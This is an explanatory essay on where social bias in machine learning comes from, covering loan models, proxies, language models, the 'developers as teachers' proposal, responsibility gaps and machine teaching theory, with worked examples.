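# Bias in machine learning systems, and how far choices in training and teaching can limit it

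## What bias means and how a system learns it

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples rather than hand-written rules. To predict which loan applicants will repay, for instance, a programmer gives a computer the records of past borrowers, and a training procedure searches for a rule that fits them. Banks, hospitals, employers and courts use systems built this way, as does anyone who uses a chatbot. Some of these systems treat groups of people differently. Commercial face-analysis software has performed much worse on dark-skinned women than on other people. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. A system has a social bias, or bias for short, when it systematically treats or portrays groups of people differently in a way that people judge unfair.

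Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, object to the common explanation that a system is biased because its data were biased. They recall the heated argument that broke out when a prominent researcher said this in public. In their view, the explanation treats data as simply found, when people chose what to record, about whom, and how. We need some vocabulary before we can ask how much of a finished system's bias comes from choices like these and how much would have been there whatever the developers did.

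### Three senses of the word

*Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) gives the usual statistical definition of bias as the difference between a method's expected estimate and the true value. Bias in this sense has nothing to do with prejudice. For example, the simplest way of estimating a population's variance from a sample gives a result that is slightly too low on average, and a small correction fixes this. Often bias comes from who ends up in the sample. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) gives the example of a survey sign-up sheet posted so high on the wall that the people in the sample average 210 cm tall, in a population that averages 170 cm. A gap in one sample could be chance, but it counts as bias if the same procedure would keep producing it. If skewed selection is the only problem, adding the missing people solves it.

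Inductive bias is different because every learning method needs it. It is the set of built-in preferences a method uses to choose among rules that fit the same data. Suppose a bank knows four yes-or-no facts about each applicant, which makes 16 possible types of applicant. The bank has seen ten of these types, and all applicants of the same type behave alike. A rule must also predict "repays" or "defaults" for the other six types, and there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to do that, all of which fit the records perfectly. For any unseen type, exactly half of the 64 rules predict repayment, so the bank can't choose between the two predictions from the records alone.

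In general, with *n* possible cases, *k* possible labels and *m* cases already seen, *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ rules match the data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that no algorithm depending only on the training data can tell these rules apart, and that a statistician who starts by giving them all equal credence is no better off. Results like this are called no-free-lunch theorems. Some people conclude from them that all learning algorithms are equally unjustified. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) reply that this conclusion assumes an algorithm must work from data alone. They accept the weaker conclusion that any procedure that does work from data alone must have some inductive bias.

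Somebody, knowingly or not, supplies the system with a preference, such as one for straight lines. *The Technology of Outrage* (Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord, 2024) gives the example of a model that can only draw the line *y* = *Ax* + *B*. If the truth is the curve *y* = *x*², more data will not make the model fit it. According to an appendix to *How to Shift Bias*, statistical bias is lowest when this kind of preference, called inductive bias, is strong and correct, and highest when it is strong and incorrect.

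Social bias involves a moral judgement that the other two senses lack. The international standards bodies define bias more broadly, as any systematic difference in the treatment of objects, people or groups. By that definition, a model that sorts offenders into likely and unlikely reoffenders is biased by design, and *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness Metrics in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that no model could do the job otherwise. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, make the same point about lending. Rejecting applicants for very low income and rejecting them for their ethnicity are technically the same operation, but people accept or even demand the first and condemn the second on moral grounds.

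Data can carry societal bias without having statistical bias. American redlining kept Black families out of many neighbourhoods. As *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) explains, a perfectly accurate record of where people now live has no statistical bias but still carries the effects of that discrimination. If officials also recorded some districts' housing less reliably than others, the record would have statistical bias too. Better record-keeping would fix only the statistical bias, and *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) warns that societal bias may have no technical solution.

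Inductive bias can also work against social bias, as Hellström and colleagues show algebraically. Requiring a model to have the same error rate for two groups amounts to excluding, before the search begins, every rule that breaks the requirement. The method then searches a smaller set of rules, which is what a stronger inductive bias means. The search also becomes considerably harder, so in practice developers approximate. Developers cannot remove all preferences from a learner, but they can choose some of them to limit bias.

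### How a loan model comes to be

A bank wants software to screen loan applicants for creditworthiness. Its data doesn't record creditworthiness directly, so the team has to predict something the bank did record. A system trained to predict whether someone repaid a previous loan will differ from one trained to predict whether a loan officer approved the application. The team must also decide whom to study, such as everyone in the state, people with credit cards, or past applicants. Past applicants are the convenient choice, but using only their data leaves out everyone who never applied because they expected a refusal.

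The recorded answer attached to each past case is its *label*. If the labels are loan officers' old decisions, training will reproduce whatever prejudice those officers had, and the model will look accurate when tested against the same labels. Hellström and colleagues observe that a model could show equal error rates for every group on such a test and still be exactly as biased as the officers were. That model would suit a broker who wants to predict the bank's decisions, but not a bank that uses it to make them.

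Repayment records what happened rather than what an official thought, so it seems a better label, but the bank only knows whether people repaid if it lent to them. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the same problem in courts, where the records of how released defendants behaved contain few members of a group if judges released few of them.

Developers then choose the *features*, the pieces of information about each case that the system may use, such as income, debts, number of credit cards and occupation. They estimate missing values in credit histories and merge thousands of job titles into a few broad categories. Each of these seemingly routine steps determines which differences between applicants the model can detect.

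Training then needs a quantity to make as small as possible, the *training objective*. A common one adds up squared errors. Write *x* for an applicant's features, *y* for the label (1 if the applicant repaid, 0 if not) and *f*(*x*) for the model's prediction. Training looks for the rule *f* with the smallest

L(*f*) = Σ (*f*(*x*) − *y*)²,

summed over all the applicants in the training data. Every applicant counts equally, which sounds fair and has an awkward consequence. Take 1,000 applicants, 50 of them from a minority, and a rule with an average squared error of 0.2 for everybody. A second rule halves the error for the 950 and doubles it for the 50. The total falls from 200 to 115, so training prefers the second rule. Nothing in the formula refers to groups at all.

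Suresh and Guttag's version of the example divides 1,000 records into 600 for training, 100 for comparing candidate models and 300 for the final test. If a minority makes up five per cent of the records, about 15 of the 300 people in the final test belong to it. The model could score well overall and still be useless for them, and 15 cases are too few to find out. The team also has to decide which mistakes count. Applicants mind most about undeserved refusals, while lenders mind most about unpaid loans, and several reasonable measures of equal treatment cannot all be met at once.

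The model produces a score, and the bank lends to people above some threshold. Hellström and colleagues show how this step can also disadvantage groups with few records. Some systems approve an application only if the model is sufficiently confident, and models are usually less confident about these groups. A member of such a group can therefore be denied even when the model's prediction is "approve".

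Finally, a loan officer decides whether to follow the score. The decision affects the applicant's later credit record, which becomes training data for the next model. Baumann describes this as a feedback loop. A wrongly refused applicant can't produce the repayment history that would show the mistake.

### Why deleting race leaves race in the data

Deleting the column for race does not fully guard against bias, because other columns carry much of the same information. A *proxy* is a feature or label that stands in for something else, as postcode can for race.

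Suppose 500 Black and 500 white people apply for loans, and 400 of the Black applicants but only 100 of the white applicants live in the north of the city. Past lenders refused most applicants from the north. A model trained on those decisions, without data on race, learns to approve everyone except northerners. It approves 80 per cent of the white applicants and 20 per cent of the Black applicants. Removing postcodes from the data as well may help less than hoped, because first names, schools and employers also correlate with race, and a model can combine many weak correlations into a strong predictor.

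Amazon used ten years of its own hiring data to train a tool to rate job applications, and the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) report in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that taking out the gendered terms did not remove the bias, because the model picked up other proxies for gender.

Labels can also be proxies, and deleting features does not fix a label. One health-care program, for example, used the cost of patients' treatment as a measure of how ill they were.

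Deletion also creates problems. A bank that keeps no record of race cannot check whether its model treats races differently. And sometimes a model must account for a group difference to work. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of HbA1c, a blood measure of long-term sugar levels, whose relationship to the complications of diabetes varies with ancestry. A model that ignores ancestry may therefore misjudge some patients. Deletion can still help, because a model that used race directly could discriminate more precisely than one working from postcodes. But the fact that a system does not use race is weak evidence about how it treats people of different races.

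### Seven sources of harm

The loan example already included most of the points where bias can arise. Suresh and Guttag sort these into seven categories, which can overlap. The examples below are theirs.

| Source | Definition | Example | A developer's choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The world, even when accurately recorded, leads a model to harmful results. | Word representations learned from text associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men. | No, though developers choose whether to reproduce it |
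| Representation bias | The sample contains too little of some group for the model to work well on it. | About 45% of the photos in ImageNet, a widely used collection, come from the United States and 1% from China. | Mostly yes |
| Measurement bias | A feature or label is a poor stand-in for the thing of interest, or a poorer one for some groups. | Arrests stand in for crime, although police patrol minority communities more heavily. | Yes, within the limits of existing records |
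| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups for whom the same input means different things. | General-purpose text software can read a local rapper's lyrics as aggression in the tweets of gang-involved Chicago youth. | Yes |
| Learning bias | Modelling choices widen the gaps in performance between groups. | Compressing a model to save space costs most accuracy on under-represented cases. | Yes |
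| Evaluation bias | The test data do not resemble the people the system will serve. | Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of two common face benchmarks, so testers missed the high error rates. | Yes, though often a whole field's |
| Deployment bias | People use the system for a different task, or in a different way, than its builders planned. | Courts use scores designed to predict reoffending to help set the length of sentences. | Shared with whoever buys and uses it |

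Suresh and Guttag's formal version of the pipeline makes it fairly easy to divide the sources of bias by who controls them, though they do not do this themselves. They treat the pipeline as a chain of functions. One draws a sample from the population, and two more turn the things of interest into recorded features and labels. The rest, in order, are the learned rule, a function that computes the test score, and a function that turns a prediction into a decision. Developers set most of these, but they do not set the population they start from, and an institution usually controls the last step.

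A remedy aimed at the wrong function does nothing. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with a story of two colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her model misses heart attacks in women more often than in men. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. Her co-worker finds that his model for rating job candidates rarely rates women as suitable, so he also collects more examples of women. This doesn't help, because his labels are ratings by people who marked women down, and the new labels have the same bias.

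Even where a lack of data is the real problem, collecting more can introduce bias. Bridewell and colleagues imagine a developer who notices that a data set has too few low-income households and adds more from one convenient region. The data set is now balanced by income, but the model has learned what poverty looks like in that region.

It is particularly hard to hold developers responsible for historical bias, because they did not create it and perfect measurement would not remove it. Suresh and Guttag suggest that deliberately sampling data so that it differs from the world as it is may help, but someone must then decide what the world should look like instead.

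### Being refused and being portrayed

The loan model can harm people by withholding something from them. Suresh and Guttag, following earlier work by Solon Barocas and colleagues, call this *allocative* harm. They contrast it with *representational* harm, in which a system stigmatises or stereotypes a group, whether or not it withholds anything.

In 2018, women ran about five per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and a Google image search for "CEO" returned mostly pictures of men. One could defend those results as accurate. Google reportedly changed them to show more women, and Hellström and colleagues treat this change as a case where the standard is the world as it should be.

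Allocative harm gets more attention than representational harm, partly because it is easier to measure. Researchers can count refusals, but they have no comparable way to measure what people come to believe after seeing ten thousand pictures of male executives. The two harms also reinforce each other, since a stereotype in one system can become an input to another that decides who gets an interview.

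### How a language model differs

Today's chatbots run on language models, which are systems that produce text. In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, a language model receives enormous amounts of text and learns to predict the next word or piece of a word. The label is whatever the original writer wrote next. Unlike the loan model's training, this stage doesn't depend on loan officers' judgments or a team's definition of "creditworthy", so developers have no labelling decision to get wrong.

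The choice of text also matters, because text is full of associations. Hellström and colleagues describe a simple way to measure them, which is to divide the number of times a word such as "cooking" occurs with "woman" by the number of times it occurs with either "woman" or "man". A result above one half means the data associate the word more with women. A model that predicts such text well will have to reproduce the association to some extent, because it helps predict the next word. Training can also enlarge the difference.

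After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or decline requests. Developers teach it to do so through *post-training*, in which they train it further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its answers, or written principles. This stage again introduces human judgement, from the people who write the examples and rate the answers.

Raters bring their own biases. Darapaneni and colleagues cite 2019 research on a related task, labelling tweets as toxic. Annotators labelled tweets in African-American English as toxic far more often than tweets in standard English with the same meaning, and moderation software trained on those labels also flagged Black users' posts more often. Ratings of a chatbot's answers could be biased in a similar way, although the tweet study does not show that they are.

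Developers also have quite different amounts of control in the two stages. Pretraining uses far too much text for anyone to read, so developers select and filter it in bulk. Post-training uses much less material, and people can inspect a good part of it. But post-training starts with a model that has already absorbed the associations in the pretraining text, and experiments are needed to find out whether it removes them or only changes how the model talks.

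A language model can also be used for many different tasks. The bank's team knew they were building a tool to screen loans, but the developer of a general chatbot does not know who will paste in a loan application and ask for a recommendation, or who will ask for a story about a nurse. The same model can therefore cause both allocative and representational harm.

Darapaneni and colleagues name two sources of bias in deployment that are missing from Suresh and Guttag's list. A chatbot that looks up documents before answering will do worse for people whose language or circumstances the documents barely cover. A chatbot that keeps notes about its users may record a guess, such as "likely low income", and treat it as fact in every later conversation.

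## The proposal that developers are teachers

Almost every source of bias in the loan example involved somebody's decision. In *The Algorithms Aren't Biased, We Are*, Rahul Bhargava proposes that we think of the people who make such decisions as teachers. Bhargava, a technologist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote the essay for organisations thinking of using AI. Its original date and place of publication are uncertain, but the data-science site KDnuggets reposted it in January 2019.

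Bhargava blames a condescending high-school physics teacher for his belief that he will never be good at physics. He credits his lasting interest in maths to a teacher who gave students donuts for solving bonus problems. He argues that teachers matter even more for machines, because machines have no earlier experience or beliefs. He would therefore ask of any machine learning project what the textbook is and who the teacher is.

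In Bhargava's analogy, the training data is the textbook. For a model that predicts whether people will repay very small loans, the data might be the payment histories of existing borrowers. The developer, as the teacher, decides which questions to ask and what matters. For Bhargava, this mostly means choosing features. His candidates for the loan model include the length and size of the loan, whether the borrower has a mobile phone, marital status and race. He admits that developers often leave this choice to statistics, or to whatever the data happen to include.

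The proposal includes renaming machine learning "machine teaching". The new name is meant to shift developers' attention from what the machine is picking up to what they are putting in. Under the proposal, developers should feel responsible for a model as teachers do for their students' learning, and perhaps proud of it too.

The essay also compares algorithms to mirrors, which doesn't fit well with its comparison of developers to teachers. According to Bhargava, software that recommends prison sentences discriminates because American courts do, and translation software makes doctors male and nurses female because news and literature do. But a mirror can't be taught, and if a system only reflected society, it would hardly matter who built it or how carefully. The meaning of "we" in the title also shifts from the developers who choose the data to everyone whose judgments and writing ended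 up in it.

Another of his examples better fits the idea of developers as teachers, because it involves an objective that a company chose. He says a social media feed spreads false stories because its training taught it to share what lots of other people share, true or not.

### Three claims

Bhargava's proposal contains three claims, which he doesn't separate. The *causal claim* is that developers' choices of data, features, objectives and feedback determine what a system learns, including its biases. The *moral claim* is that developers are accountable for what the system learns. The *practical claim* is that better choices can limit bias.

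Any of these could be true without the others. A team might cause a bias through a choice that nobody could have known was harmful at the time, and it would be odd to blame them. A hospital that buys a biased program and never tests it may deserve much of the blame, although its staff chose none of the data. And a team's choice of label can determine a model's bias even when every available label reflects the same prejudice and no better choice exists.

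Experiments can test the causal claim by changing one choice and keeping the rest fixed. *Biased Programmers?* (2020), for example, tries to measure how much biased data and biased programmers (in Bhargava's terms, the textbook and the teacher) each contribute. Tests of the practical claim compare systems with and without an attempted improvement. No experiment can settle the moral claim, but it depends on facts about what developers knew and could have done.

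Bhargava offers little evidence for the practical claim. He is heartened by Microsoft's efforts to undo gender bias in public language models but doesn't say how well they worked. The other "corrective lenses" he lists include investigative journalism, books, legal debates, city ordinances and the Algorithmic Justice League, which his colleague Joy Buolamwini leads. Nearly all of these put pressure on developers from outside, which suggests that developers' own sense of responsibility as teachers may not be enough to limit bias.

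Researchers at MIT Libraries and Harvard found that many of the most common methods for making algorithms less biased do little to address inequality, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Machines don’t necessarily fix our biases, they mirror them* (2019).

### Turing's child, Microsoft's gardener and De Kai's parents

The idea of teaching a machine is much older than Bhargava's essay. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing estimated that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write a program that could pass for a human in conversation, if none of their work had to be discarded. He thought it would be quicker to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it.

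Turing described an adult mind as the product of its initial state, its education, and other experience that nobody would call education. Bhargava's teacher controls only the education. A machine's initial state corresponds roughly to its inductive bias, and its other experience would include whatever users do to it after release. Turing hoped the initial state could be simple, because he presumed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. The no-free-lunch results, however, rule out a completely blank learner.

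Turing also saw that rewards and punishments are a slow way to teach. If the teacher uses nothing else, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every "no", would be hit many times before finishing. Turing therefore wanted teachers to be able to give orders in a language too. Chatbot developers now use a similar mixture of ratings, examples and written principles.

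Turing warned that the teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. An ordinary programmer, by contrast, tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Bhargava calls developers teachers to show how much control they have, whereas Turing's teacher has less control than a programmer. The causal claim still holds, because people can shape things whose insides they don't understand, but the moral claim becomes harder to defend.

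*Machine Teaching* (Simard, Amershi and colleagues, 2017), a Microsoft Research paper, uses Bhargava's preferred name for something else. It defines machine learning research as work on making the learner better, and machine teaching research as work on making the teacher more productive at building models. Simard and colleagues worry that too few people can build models. They want someone who knows about gardening to be able to teach a model about it without understanding the learning algorithm, much as programmers write software without writing machine code. The definition does not mention fairness, and a more productive teacher could also build a discriminatory loan model more quickly.

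One of the proposal's examples is relevant to bias. Someone is labelling web pages as "gardening" or "not gardening". She first counts the pages of botanical gardens as gardening, then decides they don't belong and has to relabel them. Theorists usually use "machine teaching" to mean designing data or feedback for a target the teacher already has in mind, but this labeller discovers her target while she teaches. A team that wants a fair loan model may likewise find out what it means by "fair" only when it sees whom the model refuses.

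In *An Excerpt from Raising AI* (2025), De Kai, a pioneer of online translation software, argues that everyone teaches AI, because recommendation systems and chatbots imitate the people who use them. On this view, each user is a parent and role model who must understand that "we are the training data". This makes some sense for recommendation feeds, which do learn from clicks. But one well-behaved user among billions changes very little, and the company decides which behaviour its system imitates. De Kai also wants society to draw up guidelines together, so that the burden does not fall on individual users alone, but any one company can still easily disown a duty that everyone shares.

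### Mirrors and second-hand pupils

Many computer scientists say that algorithms cannot be biased. According to Bridewell and colleagues, they mean that an algorithm is a mathematical abstraction and can't contain a prejudice, and they don't deny the well-documented cases of bias. Pedro Domingos, for instance, wrote that such formulas can't be racist any more than *y* = *ax* + *b* can.

*Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms* (2020), a blog post, replies that if *x* is biased, then *ax* + *b* will be too. Suppose police records overstate crime in one district by 10 offences per 1,000 residents, and a model multiplies the recorded figure by 2. The district's score is then 20 too high, even though nothing in the formula singles out that district.

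Catherine Stinson's *Fuck the Algorithm* describes a case where a procedure caused harm even though its data were accurate. For the 2020–21 school year, school boards around Toronto sorted children attending online school into virtual classes by surname. Hiring fell behind, and the classes at the end of the alphabet had no teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. In US census data from 2000, Stinson found that 6.8 per cent of Asian and Pacific Islander people had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75 per cent of white people.

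Alphabetical order isn't always biased. Stinson once supervised a university maths exam where students were divided between halls alphabetically. The last group included about 80 students whose names began with Z, all but one of them Asian. This disadvantaged nobody, because all the halls had the same lighting, desks and paper.

The Toronto case supports comparing developers to teachers rather than comparing a biased system to a mirror. Somebody chose alphabetical order and could have drawn names at random instead, which would have spread the delay across ethnic groups. The proposal's causal claim only has to include the choice of procedure along with the choices of textbook and features.

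The causal claim is harder to defend for developers who build on models that other people trained. In 2020 a tool for sharpening blurred photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the data. He wrote that the network had been pretrained mainly on pictures of white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. If he was right, any developer who used that pretrained network would have inherited its bias towards white faces.

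A firm that fine-tunes a language model starts with one already pretrained on text the firm didn't choose, so Bhargava's remark that machines bring no prior experience to the lesson doesn't fit this case. The firm does choose the model, as a school picks a textbook it didn't write, and it can test several before building on one. But if all of them were trained on similar text, that choice may not help much, and more of the responsibility then belongs to the companies that did the pretraining.

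### Who answers for a machine that learns

The best-known argument against the moral claim comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which holds that people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. This works well for ordinary machines. If you burn your house down while using a candle normally, you are responsible, because everyone knows how candles work. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. If a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars loses it in a sandstorm because of poor visibility and the long radio delay, nobody is responsible.

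Matthias then supposes that the vehicle can learn. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses them to choose its route. If it falls into a hole, the operator gave no command that led to this, and the programmer can say that the program was sound and that the vehicle based its decision on facts it gathered on Mars. Matthias also imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. He concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be responsible for what they do, and that society must either give them up, which he considers unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

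Matthias's argument is stronger for single events than for bias. The lift's manufacturer can't predict one half-hour wait, but it could measure whether people on the 34th floor wait longer on average than people on the second. Social bias is systematic by definition, so developers with data on the groups can look for it in the same way before release. In another of his examples, developers controlled the pattern of errors by making a program for diagnosing lung cancer very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepting more false alarms in return. Matthias also concedes in a footnote that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling its product without proper warnings.

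The gap is wider when a system keeps learning in use. Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and took it down within a day, after users had got it to post racist messages. *The Human Element in Machine Learning*, from the MIT Media Lab, says more generally that chatbots that have talked with bigots "have learned to spew racist invective". So users can be teachers too. Microsoft wrote none of their messages, but it decided to let strangers influence what Tay said, so it can hardly put all the blame on them.

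Another difficulty is that "the teacher" is usually several people. Simard and colleagues describe how a product group builds a model. A *problem owner* collects data, writes guidelines for labelling it, and sends perhaps 50,000 examples to outside labellers. A machine learning expert picks the algorithm and the objective, and engineers adjust the features. When the model fails months later, some of these people may have moved to other jobs, and nobody remembers how the team collected the data. In the worst case nobody can tell whether the model is working, and "no one wants the responsibility of turning it off".

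Philosophers call the difficulty of assigning responsibility among many contributors the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that bureaucracies and corporations had this problem long before machines could learn. Schools also depend on many contributors, including heads, class teachers and textbook publishers, and they manage by assigning duties to particular posts. The moral claim about developers can still hold if it similarly applies to organisations and named roles. This is a substantial change to Bhargava's version, which relies on developers feeling responsible. An engineer who adjusted two features out of three hundred may sincerely feel that someone else was responsible for the result.

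Santoni de Sio and Mecacci count Matthias among the "fatalists", who treat the gap as new and intractable and think mainly about blame. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility, each with its own gap:

- *Culpability* is deserving blame for wrongdoing. A bank's developers might escape it if they could not have foreseen that their model would refuse a minority's applications.
- *Moral accountability* is the duty to explain one's reasons to other people. A loan officer who follows a score without understanding it can't tell an applicant why she was unsuccessful.
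- *Public accountability* is the same duty for public bodies, such as a court that uses a private company's reoffending scores.
- *Active responsibility* is the duty to pursue shared goals and prevent harm in advance. A team that only ever looks at its model's overall accuracy neglects it.

Bhargava mainly asks for active responsibility, while Matthias's argument is about culpability. Both could be right, because developers might deserve no blame for a particular bad outcome and still have had a duty to look for the bias that produced it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further in disagreeing with Matthias, arguing that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap and that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

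Blame also depends on what developers should have known. Stinson uses the philosopher Heather Douglas's distinction between recklessness, which is knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and negligence, which is being unaware of a risk one ought to know about. In 2016 two researchers, Wu and Zhang, claimed they could predict "criminality" from photographs of faces. Stinson calls this negligence because plenty of information was available on why Francis Galton's similar work in the nineteenth century was scientifically suspect and morally objectionable, and on how often criminal justice systems discriminate. She puts the Toronto school boards in a grey area. What counts as negligence also changes as cases become known. Microsoft might argue that it could not have foreseen what would happen to Tay, but the next company to let strangers train a chatbot in public would not have that excuse.

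### What to teach, and to what kind of pupil

Developers who accept all this still have to decide what to teach. The subtitle of Domingos's article says that "debiasing" algorithms really means adding bias, and in one sense he is right. Suppose translation software learned from text in which most doctors are men, and its developers make it translate half of all doctors as women. They have deliberately moved its output away from the data, in a direction they chose. But leaving the software alone would also have been a choice, because it would have kept translating nearly all doctors as men.

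Developers can still disagree about which choice is best. Some might want translations to match the actual share of women among doctors, some might want an even split, and others might want the software to offer both translations and let the user pick. Bhargava wants us to make sure that we see the future we want to see, but people may want different futures.

People also argue fiercely about how schools should teach history. Public authorities still settle the curriculum, and nobody concludes that teachers bear no responsibility. Disagreement about bias therefore does little to weaken the moral claim, as long as outsiders can see what developers chose and object to it. It weakens the practical claim more, because two teams might each succeed in limiting what they regard as bias and still consider the other's system biased.

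Software also differs from a human pupil. Teachers become less responsible for children as the children grow up and become answerable for what they do, but a loan model never becomes answerable for its decisions. A schoolteacher's first duty is to the pupil, whereas a developer's is to third parties such as loan applicants. De Kai's talk of parents and role models makes these differences easier to forget. Turing was more careful, and noted that his definitions of reward and punishment did not presuppose any feelings in the machine.

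In Bhargava's defence, he compares developers to teachers to take the blame off the software, and he needs little else from the metaphor. Anyone who dislikes it can use Simard and colleagues' comparison with programming instead. A programmer who finds a fault edits the code, compiles it and tests it again, just as a developer who finds a fault in a model edits the labels or features, retrains the model and tests it again. The developer has just as much of a duty to check the result.

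## What theory says a teacher can achieve

The theory of machine teaching gives some support to Bhargava's practical claim that better choices can limit bias, because it shows how much a teacher can achieve by picking the right examples. But theorems about fairness show that no teacher can achieve some combinations of goals.

### Two examples instead of a thousand

In machine teaching theory, the teacher tries to teach a known rule with as few examples as possible. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) begins with a learner that must find a cut-off between 0 and 1. Cases at or above the cut-off are a "yes", and the rest are a "no". Suppose the true cut-off is 0.3 and the teacher will accept an error of 0.001.

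If the examples arrive at random, the learner knows only that the cut-off lies between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". With *n* examples that gap is typically about 1/*n*, so the learner needs about 1,000 examples to narrow it to 0.001. A learner that can choose its own questions asks about 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.375, halving the remaining interval each time, so ten questions narrow it to 1/1,024. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two examples, a "no" at 0.2995 and a "yes" at 0.3005, because any rule that fits both has its cut-off between them. To make the error ten times smaller, the first learner needs about 10,000 examples, the second needs three or four more questions, and the teacher still needs two examples.

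Theorists call the teacher's examples a *teaching set*. The *teaching dimension* of a rule is the size of the smallest set that leaves the learner with that rule and no other. If an exam gives whole marks and the pass mark is 50, the teaching dimension is 2, because a fail at 49 and a pass at 50 rule out every other pass mark. Zhu and colleagues show that two examples can also be enough when there are many features. Their learner draws a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, so the teacher places one example on each side, with the desired boundary halfway between them.

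This strongly supports the causal claim, at least for simple learners, because the teacher determines what the machine learns just by choosing its data. But the mathematics works for any target, so two examples can teach a discriminatory cut-off as easily as a fair one. Zhu and colleagues point out that someone who sabotages a system by tampering with its training data is solving the same problem as the teacher.

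### One optimisation inside another

Write *D* for the training set and θ for the model that the learner gets from it. The teacher's problem is then to

choose *D* to minimise Risk(θ) + η × Cost(*D*), where θ = Learn(*D*).

The risk measures how far the resulting model falls short of the teacher's goal, for example as the squared distance between θ and the target. The cost might be the number of examples, and η is the weight the teacher gives it. The problem is hard because Learn(*D*) is usually an optimisation too. For each data set the teacher considers, the teacher has to work out which model the learner would end up with after minimising its training objective on that data.

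Zhu and colleagues allow the risk to be the model's error on a separate set of test cases, so the teacher does not need to be able to write down the target. A bank could add the difference between two groups' refusal rates to that error, and it would then be teaching for a kind of fairness. Finding the best data set is NP-hard even in simple versions of the problem, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

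### Why the teacher must know the learner

Zhu and colleagues show how much depends on the learner with *ridge regression*, a method that fits a straight line but dislikes steep ones. For a line through the origin, it picks the slope θ with the smallest

Σ (θ*x* − *y*)² + λθ².

The first part measures how badly the line fits the examples. The second penalizes steepness, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is a form of inductive bias, which every learner needs.

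Suppose λ is 1 and the teacher wants to teach a slope of 2 with one example, at *x* = 1. The correct label is 2, but given that label the learner minimises (θ − 2)² + θ², which is smallest at θ = 1. With a single example at *x* = 1, this learner always learns a slope of half the label, so the teacher must give the incorrect label 4 to teach a slope of 2.

The teacher also has to know the penalty. If λ were 2, the label 4 would produce a slope of 4/3. No single label can produce a slope of 2 for both values of λ, and Zhu and colleagues note that one data set generally can't teach several different learners perfectly. This matters for anyone who publishes a "balanced" data set for other people to train on.

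An honest teacher has alternatives. If she shows the first learner the point (10, 20), which is also on the target line, it learns a slope of 1.98. Showing it (1, 2) ninety-nine times gives the same result. With enough honest data, the penalty has little effect, but some groups do not have enough. A lender's model might include a separate adjustment for each of two groups and penalise both adjustments in this way. With the same penalty of λ = 1, a group with 99 records gets 99 per cent of the adjustment it needs, while a group with one record gets half.

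A teacher who doesn't know the penalty can sometimes find it by testing the learner. If the learner predicts 1 at *x* = 1 after seeing the honest example, the teacher can infer that λ is 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest alternating between teaching and testing, since a real learner's answers may be noisy.

### Finding biased labels with a few trusted ones

The bank from the earlier example doesn't start with an empty page. It has thousands of old decisions, some of them prejudiced, and experts with time to check only a few. Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, designed a method for this situation called DUTI. It needs the training data, the learning algorithm and a few *trusted items*, which are cases whose correct labels experts have established. It looks for the smallest set of label changes that would make the trained model agree with the trusted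 items and with the changed labels. A human expert then examines the labels that DUTI wanted to change. (Reweighing, another way to alter the data, leaves labels alone and changes how much each example counts.)

Zhang and colleagues introduce DUTI with invented hiring data based on *Harry Potter*. Each Hogwarts student has one score for education and another for magical ancestry, and a label records whether the Ministry of Magic hired them. The researchers stipulate that a fair decision depends only on whether the education score is above 0.5, but the Ministry has tended to reject well-educated students from non-magical families. A model trained on the Ministry's records learns this prejudice. Two students with trusted labels are too few to train a model on, but DUTI can use them to find wrongly rejected students in the records. When asked for 12 suspects, two simpler methods included students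 below the education cut-off, whose labels were correct. DUTI also did better overall across 100 randomly generated versions of the data.

Whether DUTI can find the bias depends on which students the experts check. If both trusted students came from old magical families, and the Ministry had hired the educated one and rejected the uneducated one, both labels would be right, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and neither would reveal the prejudice. So somebody probably has to suspect where the bias is before DUTI can find it.

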